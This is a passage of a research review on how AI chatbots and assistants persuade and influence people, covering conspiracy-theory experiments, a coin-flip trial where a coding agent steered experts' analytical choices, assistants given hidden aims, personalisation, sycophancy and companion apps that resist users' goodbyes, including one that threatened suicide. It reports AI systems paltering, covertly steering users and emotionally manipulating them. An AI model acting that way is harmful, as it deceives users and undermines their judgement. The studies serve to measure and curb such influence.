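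Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief the most, even though it made false claims less often (about 41% of its claims) than Grok 4 (82%) or Gemini 3 Pro (89%). The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of false claims. But it fits the finding from the Levers experiments that models' persuasiveness did not come from false claims.

After each conversation in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction was immediate, addressed the exact claims the person had just heard, and came with an admission of the deception. Someone who hears a misleading argument at home may never receive a correction, and a general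 article about the theory may not mention the claim that convinced them.

### Whether people are responding to reasons

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that people often confuse persuasion by reasons with manipulation by deception. Most of what these chatbots did looks like persuasion by reasons, at least on the surface. People read claims, typed objections and read the replies, and chatbots with more evidence to offer changed their views more. None of this literally bypasses rational agency. People's new beliefs also reversed after correction, which suggests that those beliefs still responded to evidence.

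Personal data changes this less than one might think. Caffier and colleagues cite the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people think harder about a message when it concerns them personally. If Dana reads that a loan will cost her 60 euros a month of her salary, she has more reason to do the sums than if she reads about an average borrower. Personalisation would then engage her reasoning. But it could also keep her from considering the interest on the loan at all, so the theory doesn't settle whether personalisation generally engages reasoning or bypasses it.

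The same theory gives a reason to doubt that factual density persuades people only through the quality of the facts. In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Students who would be affected by the exam were persuaded by strong arguments and put off by weak ones. Students who would not be affected found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. They seem to have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a good case. Some of the people who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots may have done the same, particularly on issues they cared little about. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of claims fixed and vary their quality.

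People can also weigh every claim carefully and still be misled if the claims are false or unfairly selected. A nine-minute conversation with 25 claims contains one about every 20 seconds, while looking up a single statistic may take several minutes. Most people will therefore rely on the chatbot being generally accurate, which is sensible when most of its claims are true. Costello and colleagues describe the persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", since a false claim can look just like a true one to someone who has no time to check it.

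Selection is harder to notice. Suppose that 40 facts bear on a conspiracy theory. Ten of them make it somewhat more likely, each multiplying the odds in its favour by 1.2, and the other 30 make it less likely to the same degree. Somebody who starts with even odds and hears all 40 should end up with odds of

$$1.2^{10} \times 1.2^{-30} = 1.2^{-20} \approx 0.026$$

which is a probability of less than 3%. If a chatbot mentions only the ten facts in favour, the same person doing the same calculation arrives at odds of $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, or a probability of 86%. Every claim was true and every step was valid. The mistake was to treat the ten facts as a fair sample, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed it.

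Misleading people with true statements is known as paltering, and Costello and colleagues found signs of it in their data. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories increased belief in them, by about 11 points with the first two versions of GPT-4o and 5 points with the version instructed to be truthful. The sponsored chatbot misled Dana in this way when it left out the credit union, which counted as manipulation on every account.

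Many definitions of persuasion and deception depend on intentions and beliefs. The research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that these are difficult to attribute to a language model. In these experiments, though, the intention was clear because the researchers had written it into the prompt.

People were more cautious about endorsing a theory in public than about believing it privately. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and stated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for one from Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Yet these models had increased private belief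 by more than 20 points. Participants may have kept some doubts that their belief ratings didn't show, or worried about looking foolish. In either case, they were still weighing reasons against posting, even if the chatbot had supplied most of the evidence.

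## Influence from AI assistants that people do not notice

The chatbots in those experiments openly argued for a position. An assistant that helps with a task looks much less like an advocate, but it constantly makes small choices that can affect what the user decides.

Suppose Dana asks an assistant for a table comparing her two loan offers. The quick lender charges 20% a year over three years, and the credit union charges 8% over one year. The quick loan looks cheaper if the table shows monthly payments, at about 111 euros against 261, but the credit union looks cheaper if it shows the total she would repay, at about 3,132 euros against 4,014. Both tables are correct, and both measures matter to someone on a tight budget. Dana may see only one of them and not realise that the assistant chose which to show.

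An assistant can also influence a user's choice by naming one option first, so that the user compares the others with it, by giving reasons for that option only, or by leaving an option out. Sometimes a company has given the assistant an aim that the user doesn't know about. But an assistant can also favour one option because of how it was trained, even if nobody intended it to.

### The coin-flip trial

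In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial to test the assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the trial in October 2026, and its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption.

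Researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each participant analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

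The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
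| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

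On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50%. Put another way, an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival:

$$0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed, and it matched their choice by chance half the time.

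Among participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. But the agent stated its preference before the participant did in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none of them suspected a coin flip.

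The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference made a recommendation 17 points more common, but if the preference had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 7% of such trials (p = 0.069), which is above the usual 5% limit. The agent's preference also made participants 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result was even less certain (p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

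The agent may not have needed to argue for a recommendation, though. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, so finding a gain of 6% would support expansion, while finding 1% would support closure. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the four coin flips for the analytical decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because they had not planned this analysis in advance and there were only about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of coin flips.

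The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration makes it easier to choose an analysis that gives an attractive result, but that could not plausibly explain an effect as large as 72 points.

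The researchers instructed the agent to take sides, which is the least realistic feature of the trial. But an agent without these instructions also favoured particular options, choosing the same five in 91% of test runs. If many teams analyse similar data with the same assistant, they may agree because the assistant favours the same methods each time, and readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

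A coin flip determined the agent's preferences, so they were unrelated to anyone's personality, politics or past behaviour. The agent could still adapt to what participants typed, but nobody had given it a profile of them. An assistant can therefore have a large influence that people rarely mention, without using personal data to decide which way to steer them.

### Whether an honest argument can bypass someone's judgement

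The trial is not evidence of literal bypassing. Participants read arguments that were supposed to be honest and had the training to assess them.

The argument that this influence bypasses rational agency depends on the coin flip. Two analysts with the same data would often have made opposite decisions because one coin landed heads and the other tails. The coin changed only which reasons they heard, not the reasons that existed for each option. A decision that reverses while those reasons stay the same does not seem to depend on the balance of reasons.

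One reply is that the reasons barely favoured one option over the other. Both were defensible, so choosing either was not a mistake, and accepting a competent colleague's suggestion is a sensible way to settle a near-tie. The agent also had instructions to give way to clear evidence, so the trial does not show that analysts would have accepted an obviously wrong suggestion.

This reply works well for each decision on its own, but less well for all four together. Different defensible choices could lead to opposite recommendations, and a careful analyst would want to tell the board so. An analyst who has heard only one side of each choice is less likely to discover this. The agent probably gave participants less to reason about, though it did not stop them from reasoning. Its secret preference would also count as manipulative under the hidden-influence account, however honest its arguments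 were.

The low number of people who mentioned the agent is weaker evidence of unnoticed influence than it looks. Wright says participants presented Claude's analyses as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". But people who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them. Someone who takes vitamin D on a doctor's advice may explain that winters are dark, even though they remember the advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

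Participants may have known that an agent had influenced their analysis, but someone reading their explanations usually couldn't have told. This is a problem for any organisation that treats an expert's signature as proof of independent judgement. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't find this kind of influence, because the choices aren't wrong.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

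Both options in Anthropic's trial were reasonable, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial in which some assistants tried to steer people towards a worse option. Each of the 233 participants consulted one of three assistants about financial or emotional decisions. One assistant tried to help the user, another had a hidden aim, and the third had the same kind of aim and also had established psychological tactics to draw on.

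Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the version of the study published in PNAS in September 2026, gives more detail. Participants considered everyday problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. For purchases, the worse options included a nonexistent product and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. For emotional problems, they included avoidance and self-blame. The hidden instructions gave the assistant 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

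The assistants with hidden aims made participants' odds of preferring a worse option about five to eight times higher. If one person in five would have preferred a worse option anyway, multiplying those odds by five would raise the share to about 56%. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

Most participants still found the two steering assistants helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% did, compared with 97.5% for the honest assistant. For emotional decisions, 86.5% and 75.6% did, compared with 87.2%. Although the steering assistants' ratings were somewhat lower and a few participants mentioned unprompted that the assistant might have ulterior motives, a company that checked only whether most users were satisfied could easily miss the steering.

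Giving the assistant psychological tactics did not reliably make it more effective. The hidden aim alone was enough to steer participants, perhaps because an assistant with that aim already chose what to mention and recommend. The trial provides little evidence of how much personal data contributed, because the assistants had participants' personality profiles and Sabour's team did not compare them with steering assistants that lacked profiles. The decisions were also hypothetical, and in a real purchase people might check whether a fitness tracker exists before paying for it.

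In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also tested decisions with real consequences. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again, and the researchers tested whether they would commit to an action in principle and whether they would commit money to it.

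The model had a covert goal in both groups that used it. In one group, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it no techniques and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The cards also favoured one side, so comparing the model with the cards measures only what the conversation added to one-sided information. The whole effect of hearing only one side could be larger.

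The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so a test of health advice in Britain may be a poor guide to financial advice in India. The model did not consistently influence people more in conversations where it used more manipulative techniques. Similarly, extra tactics added little to the assistants' influence in the trial by Sabour's team. An auditor therefore can't judge how much a chatbot influences people by counting the manipulative techniques it uses.

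Akbulut and colleagues build on El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but they measured success as any change in belief or behaviour, including changes people made for good reasons. The study therefore shows that a model with a covert goal can influence what people do, but not how much of that influence bypassed people's reasoning. Even the version they told to be truthful would not fully qualify as rational persuasion, because their definition requires transparent goals.

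### Personal details that change choices but not ratings

In June 2026, OpenAI added a personal finance feature to ChatGPT that lets people connect their bank accounts and save facts about their finances. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment on how such details might affect people's decisions. The 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. Each stock came with arguments for and against investing, and no ranking was clearly correct.

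The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's preference. They varied two kinds of personalisation separately. Style-based personalisation adapted the AI's way of talking to the participant's personality. Context-based personalisation adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's demographic details and values. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

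Only context-based personalisation reliably changed people's rankings. The share of participants who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking about doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). With about 120 people in each group, the 24-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

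Personal data helped the AI more here than in most of the political experiments, possibly because a person's circumstances matter more when choosing an investment than when judging a policy. Somebody close to retirement, for example, has a good reason to care about risk. But the AI's ranking did not depend on the person's circumstances, so the personal details made its arguments more relevant without making its recommendation more suitable. It could tell a cautious investor why stock A was a safe choice or why stock C was, depending on which ranking it had to defend.

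The participants' opinions of the AI did not show how much it influenced them. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed their ratings of its intelligence, likeability, correctness or response quality, their trust in its performance or morals, or their willingness to use it again, though a study of 240 people could miss small changes. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, even though they rated its advice as less correct. Someone who monitored only trust ratings would misjudge which users the AI was influencing most.

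Participants noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, so the influence was not completely hidden. People can evidently feel an influence without resisting it or thinking less of its source.

### Why people may not argue back

One proposed explanation comes from Tomaino's experiments, in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. When a car dealer praises a car, most buyers silently look for the catch, because they know the dealer wants to sell it. An assistant doesn't seem to have anything to gain, so its users may not look for a catch. If they don't think of objections themselves, a one-sided argument goes largely unchallenged.

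In 39% of decisions in Anthropic's trial, participants neither took a side nor asked about the alternatives, which fits this explanation. But the trial had no human adviser making the same arguments, so it can't show whether participants would have argued more with a person. They may also have followed the agent for convenience. The agent wrote the code, so accepting its method took no effort, whereas rejecting it could mean redoing part of the analysis.

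KIberblick offers a different explanation, the anchoring effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Whoever names a figure or a solution first sets a starting point, and the others adjust it instead of looking for their own. This would explain why it matters that the agent usually spoke first. But the agent also gave reasons for its suggestions. Anchoring works without reasons, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of speaking first.

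Anchoring also happens without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. If experts can fail to notice the influence of a listed price, the fact that people argue less with AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why they miss its influence.

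The evidence on whether expertise protects people is mixed. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial. Among the stock-pickers, less expert participants seemed easier to influence, although that analysis was exploratory. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

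By contrast, experts were more careful in a study described in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026). Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less.

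The two results may be compatible. An expert who checks an agent's code can recognise a mistake, but if the agent has made a defensible choice between two methods, there is no mistake to find. Expertise could therefore protect people from an agent's bad work without protecting them from its preferences. This is only a plausible guess, because one study had 20 people and the other had 50.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

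Most of these assistants had instructions to steer people. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do without such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using 40 questions from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and another model labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies.

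When nobody had told the models to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common were appeals to logic (68.9% of replies) and framing (34.3%). In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. The researchers also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts and found at least one technique in 63.4% of them. People appealed to logic much less often than the models did and relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. They also used threats, which the models never did.

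The figure of almost 100% mostly reflects a broad definition of persuasion. If giving a logical reason counts as persuasion, any useful advice will contain it, and an assistant that gave no reasons would be harder to question. Models also tend to write long replies, which have more room for a persuasive technique than a short Reddit comment. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

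Framing is more relevant to unnoticed influence because it presents the same facts in a way that favours a conclusion. The models used framing in about a third of replies, which is similar to choosing which column to put in Dana's table. The study doesn't show how often their framing favoured a conclusion that users would have rejected if they had seen the alternative.

### Whether disclosure helps

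Telling people about influence they don't notice seems an obvious solution, and how well it works probably depends on what the assistant discloses.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI may do little to reduce its influence. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much and were just as accurate. They also cite work in which personalised messages remained more persuasive than generic ones after people learned about the personalisation. In their own study, participants recognised the personalisation without formal disclosure, and it still influenced them.

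None of these disclosures would show people which way the assistant was steering them. Dana has no reason to doubt one loan more than the other when she reads "This advice is personalised". A disclosure such as "The lender pays for this assistant" shows her whose interests the assistant may serve and prompts her to look for other lenders. This kind of disclosure might work better, but the experiments described here did not test it.

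Disclosure is harder when the preference comes from training and the company may not know about it. A developer could look for such preferences by giving an assistant the same task many times, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the same five choices in 91% of runs. The developer could then warn users that the assistant nearly always measures productivity in a certain way. Doing this for every kind of task would be impractical, but it might be feasible for common decisions in medicine, finance or policy research.

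Other remedies change the conversation instead of adding a warning. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner recommends permanent instructions that make an agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These remedies address the one-sided advice directly, but the trial did not test them. Asking users first may have only a modest effect, since 60% of the trial participants who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed.

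Working without the assistant also has drawbacks. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that AI cut the typical time from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who spent some of those 25 minutes working through the option the agent did not recommend would still finish sooner than one who worked without AI.

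## Attachment to AI companions and assistants

Most of the experiments on chatbots and assistants lasted a single session, but many people use the same assistant every day for months, some of them for company. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a shift from transactions with AI towards sustained social engagement in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. People may come to accept what a chatbot tells them because of the relationship, regardless of the reasons it gives.

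Using AI for company, social contact or emotional support is already fairly common. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had done so during the previous year, and 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Few used companion apps such as Replika, which companies market as friends or romantic partners.

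### How a conversation becomes a relationship

Suppose Dana has used the same assistant for a year. In spring she told it about her divorce. It saved a summary, which the software adds to the prompt in later conversations, so in autumn it can ask how the custody hearing went. Its replies are warm and usually take her side, and it answers at three in the morning, when she wouldn't ring a friend. Each useful answer gives her a reason to try it first next time, and she gradually loses the habit of asking anyone else. When her car breaks down, she asks the assistant about a loan and may not look elsewhere.

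In this story, Dana may like talking to the assistant, she may depend on it, and it may change her mind. These are different effects, and one can occur without another. People can enjoy a radio presenter's company for years while ignoring the presenter's politics. Many smokers depend on cigarettes they no longer enjoy, and a stranger can convince someone in ten minutes without any attachment. Evidence that people like or miss a chatbot therefore does not show that it can persuade them.

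### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a randomised trial with the people they had surveyed. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in 2025. The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought closeness by changing its internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, $h$. The researchers trained another list, $v$, that makes replies more closeness-seeking, and added some multiple of it:

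$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

They used five values of $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. At the highest value, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while at the lowest it was cold and formal. Participants could not easily undo this by asking the model to behave differently, whereas users often can when a company sets a chatbot's personality with a prompt.

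The table compares the closeness-seeking versions with the closeness-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for both, faster with closeness-seeking models |
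| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 points higher | Fell for both, faster with closeness-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only before and after |

The closeness-seeking models lost 62% of their early advantage over the cold models in how engaging participants found them. About half of this loss came from participants tiring of the closeness-seeking models, and the rest from them liking the cold ones more over time. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, which psychologists also find in addiction.

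However, people felt less understood as the weeks went on, so not every sign of attachment grew. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model permanently. Some may have been sorry that a pleasant, paid study was ending, but that can't explain why people with closeness-seeking models were sadder than the rest, because the study ended the same way for everyone.

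The researchers also recorded participants' behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies that about 28% did so.

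The difference of 16 percentage points is weaker evidence of attachment than it appears. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. Closeness-seeking models also received no more goodbyes on average than closeness-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Politeness probably explains some of these goodbyes. But people who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (66 points against 36), so the choice partly reflected their feelings.

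To look for dependence in individuals, the researchers checked whether each participant's liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45% of participants, while 23% wanted the model more but liked it less. Closeness-seeking models produced about one extra case of this second pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. This classification uses only the direction of change, so a small change counts the same as a large one.

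The summary of a talk by AISI's Anna Gausen, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), refers to "addiction-like patterns" in longitudinal studies of this kind. That may be too strong for the average participant, because people with a severe addiction carry on despite serious harm, and the closeness-seeking models had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

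### Warmth, memory and topic

The trial also shows which parts of Dana's story are likely to create attachment. Half of the participants used a model that remembered their previous conversations. They clearly noticed the memory, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or how attached they became. Memory made the model seem about 3 points more like a friend than a tool, while a closeness-seeking style made it seem 14 points more like one. Closeness-seeking models even gave people without the memory feature the impression that the model remembered them.

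Personal data therefore contributed little to attachment, just as it contributed little to persuasion in the largest political experiments. A model can seem personal even when it responds to everyone with the same warmth. The result might not hold for an assistant with years of private messages, since the memory in this trial covered at most a month of short conversations.

The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance, which the researchers measured by asking participants whether they wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. People who discussed their emotions and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed government policy, and the gap widened from about 7 points to 10 over the month. The trial could not test the effect of the model being available at any hour, because participants had one short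 session a day.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate warmth setting ($\lambda$ = 0.5), and the most intense version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more closeness-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, which is nearer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to either extreme. Gausen attributes this to companies training models on short-term preferences. If people choose between replies after a single conversation, they will tend to prefer the warmer model, because its advantage is greatest then.

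### Agreement as a service

Warm models also tend to agree with people too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues gave the model a standard sycophancy test, it scored 37% at a very cold setting and 89% at a very warm one, though both settings were more extreme than any in the trial.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

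The same study included two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title refers to "dependence", but trust and willingness to return are closer to liking a system than to being unable to do without it.

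Sycophancy nevertheless links liking to influence, because people prefer sycophantic replies and those replies also change what they intend to do. If Dana argues with her sister and asks the assistant who was right, a sycophantic reply gives her reasons to feel wronged and omits her sister's side. Dana can weigh those reasons carefully, but they are a one-sided selection, like the arguments from the one-sided chatbots in the conspiracy experiments. Here, though, she already wanted to reach the conclusion, so she has less motive to question it.

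### Apps that respond to a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they have said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people checked whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

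In five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can work without these tactics. The audit does not establish that anyone at the other companies designed the tactics, since a model could learn clingy farewells from fiction or from training that rewards long conversations.

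De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. They were free to leave after its reply. After a neutral reply, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds. If Jessie wrote that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. A guilt-inducing reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept them for 42 seconds.

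Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing". Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed, and neither did guilt, even when the message was meant to cause it. Some of the other messages made people angry, which led them to write more without staying longer. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% replied politely. Part of the extra time was probably spent repeating the goodbye.

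Attachment seems to have played little part. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But conversations this short can't show what happens in a year-long relationship, and guilt might work much better on someone who believes the companion will miss them.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) draws on diaries and interviews with more involved users, 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The apps coaxed them into longer conversations, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this is, but they described pressure that no one would put on strangers in an experiment.

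Customers may abandon apps that use the crudest tactics. When De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people an example of each tactic, guilt and physical restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that cares only about keeping its customers therefore has little reason to give up this tactic, which held people longest.

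### What distinguishes an assistant from a friend

Friends also influence each other through trust. If a friend who knows about cars tells Dana that her car is worth repairing, Dana may reasonably believe it without checking, because the friend has been right before. Trusting an assistant with a good record can be just as reasonable. Attachment threatens Dana's agency if it makes her trust the assistant more than its record justifies, or keeps her trusting it after its advice gets worse.

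The four-week trial found small signs of such a gap. Participants relied about 3 points more on closeness-seeking models without finding them more helpful. Those who discussed personal topics found the model 4 points less helpful than those who discussed policy did, but relied on it 9 points more. The second comparison is ambiguous because people can act on advice about sleep or a difficult boss more easily than on an argument about rail policy.

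One-way disclosure to a chatbot, which critics often point out, need not weaken a user's agency, because patients tell a therapist far more than they hear in return and good therapy can make them better at governing themselves. But therapists have professional duties that limit what they may do with a patient's secrets, and an assistant's maker may not have equivalent ones. A closeness-seeking model also creates an appearance of exchange by describing experiences it never had. If Dana confides in it partly because she thinks it has been through a divorce too, the trickery account of manipulation applies. Most participants in the trial were not fooled to that extent, and the average participant still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend.

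Commercial aims make a clearer difference. A friend may want Dana's company, but doesn't usually earn money for each extra minute of it. Hiniker contrasts the mutual interest of human partners with companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. A company with a profit motive can still provide honest replies, just as a paid doctor can give honest advice. The motive becomes a problem when the company benefits from something Dana would reject, such as another half hour of conversation when she has said she needs to sleep. An accounts-based label for this is "exploited weakness", where the weakness would be her loneliness.

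A friend who gives Dana bad advice also has something to lose, including her friendship. An assistant that says it needs her has no comparable stake, as far as anyone can tell. This can be an advantage, because the assistant won't envy her or want its money back. But one ordinary reason for trusting people is that they will have to live with the consequences of their advice, and that reason doesn't apply to the assistant. The company has a reputation to protect, but it may never learn that one user took a bad loan.

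Companies can also change a companion overnight. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when a companion gets a personality update, and De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions when Replika removed erotic role play. An update also undermines the best argument for trusting an assistant, which is its record of good advice. That record is evidence about the old version, and the new one may behave differently while keeping the same name, voice and memories.

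### Whether attachment makes persuasion stronger

None of these results shows that attached users are easier to persuade. AISI reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views, but that finding comes from short text conversations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the closest test so far. The researchers built a chatbot platform, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This had little effect, mainly because suitable conversations were rare. An openly persuasive conversation with some of the other users at the end worked very well.

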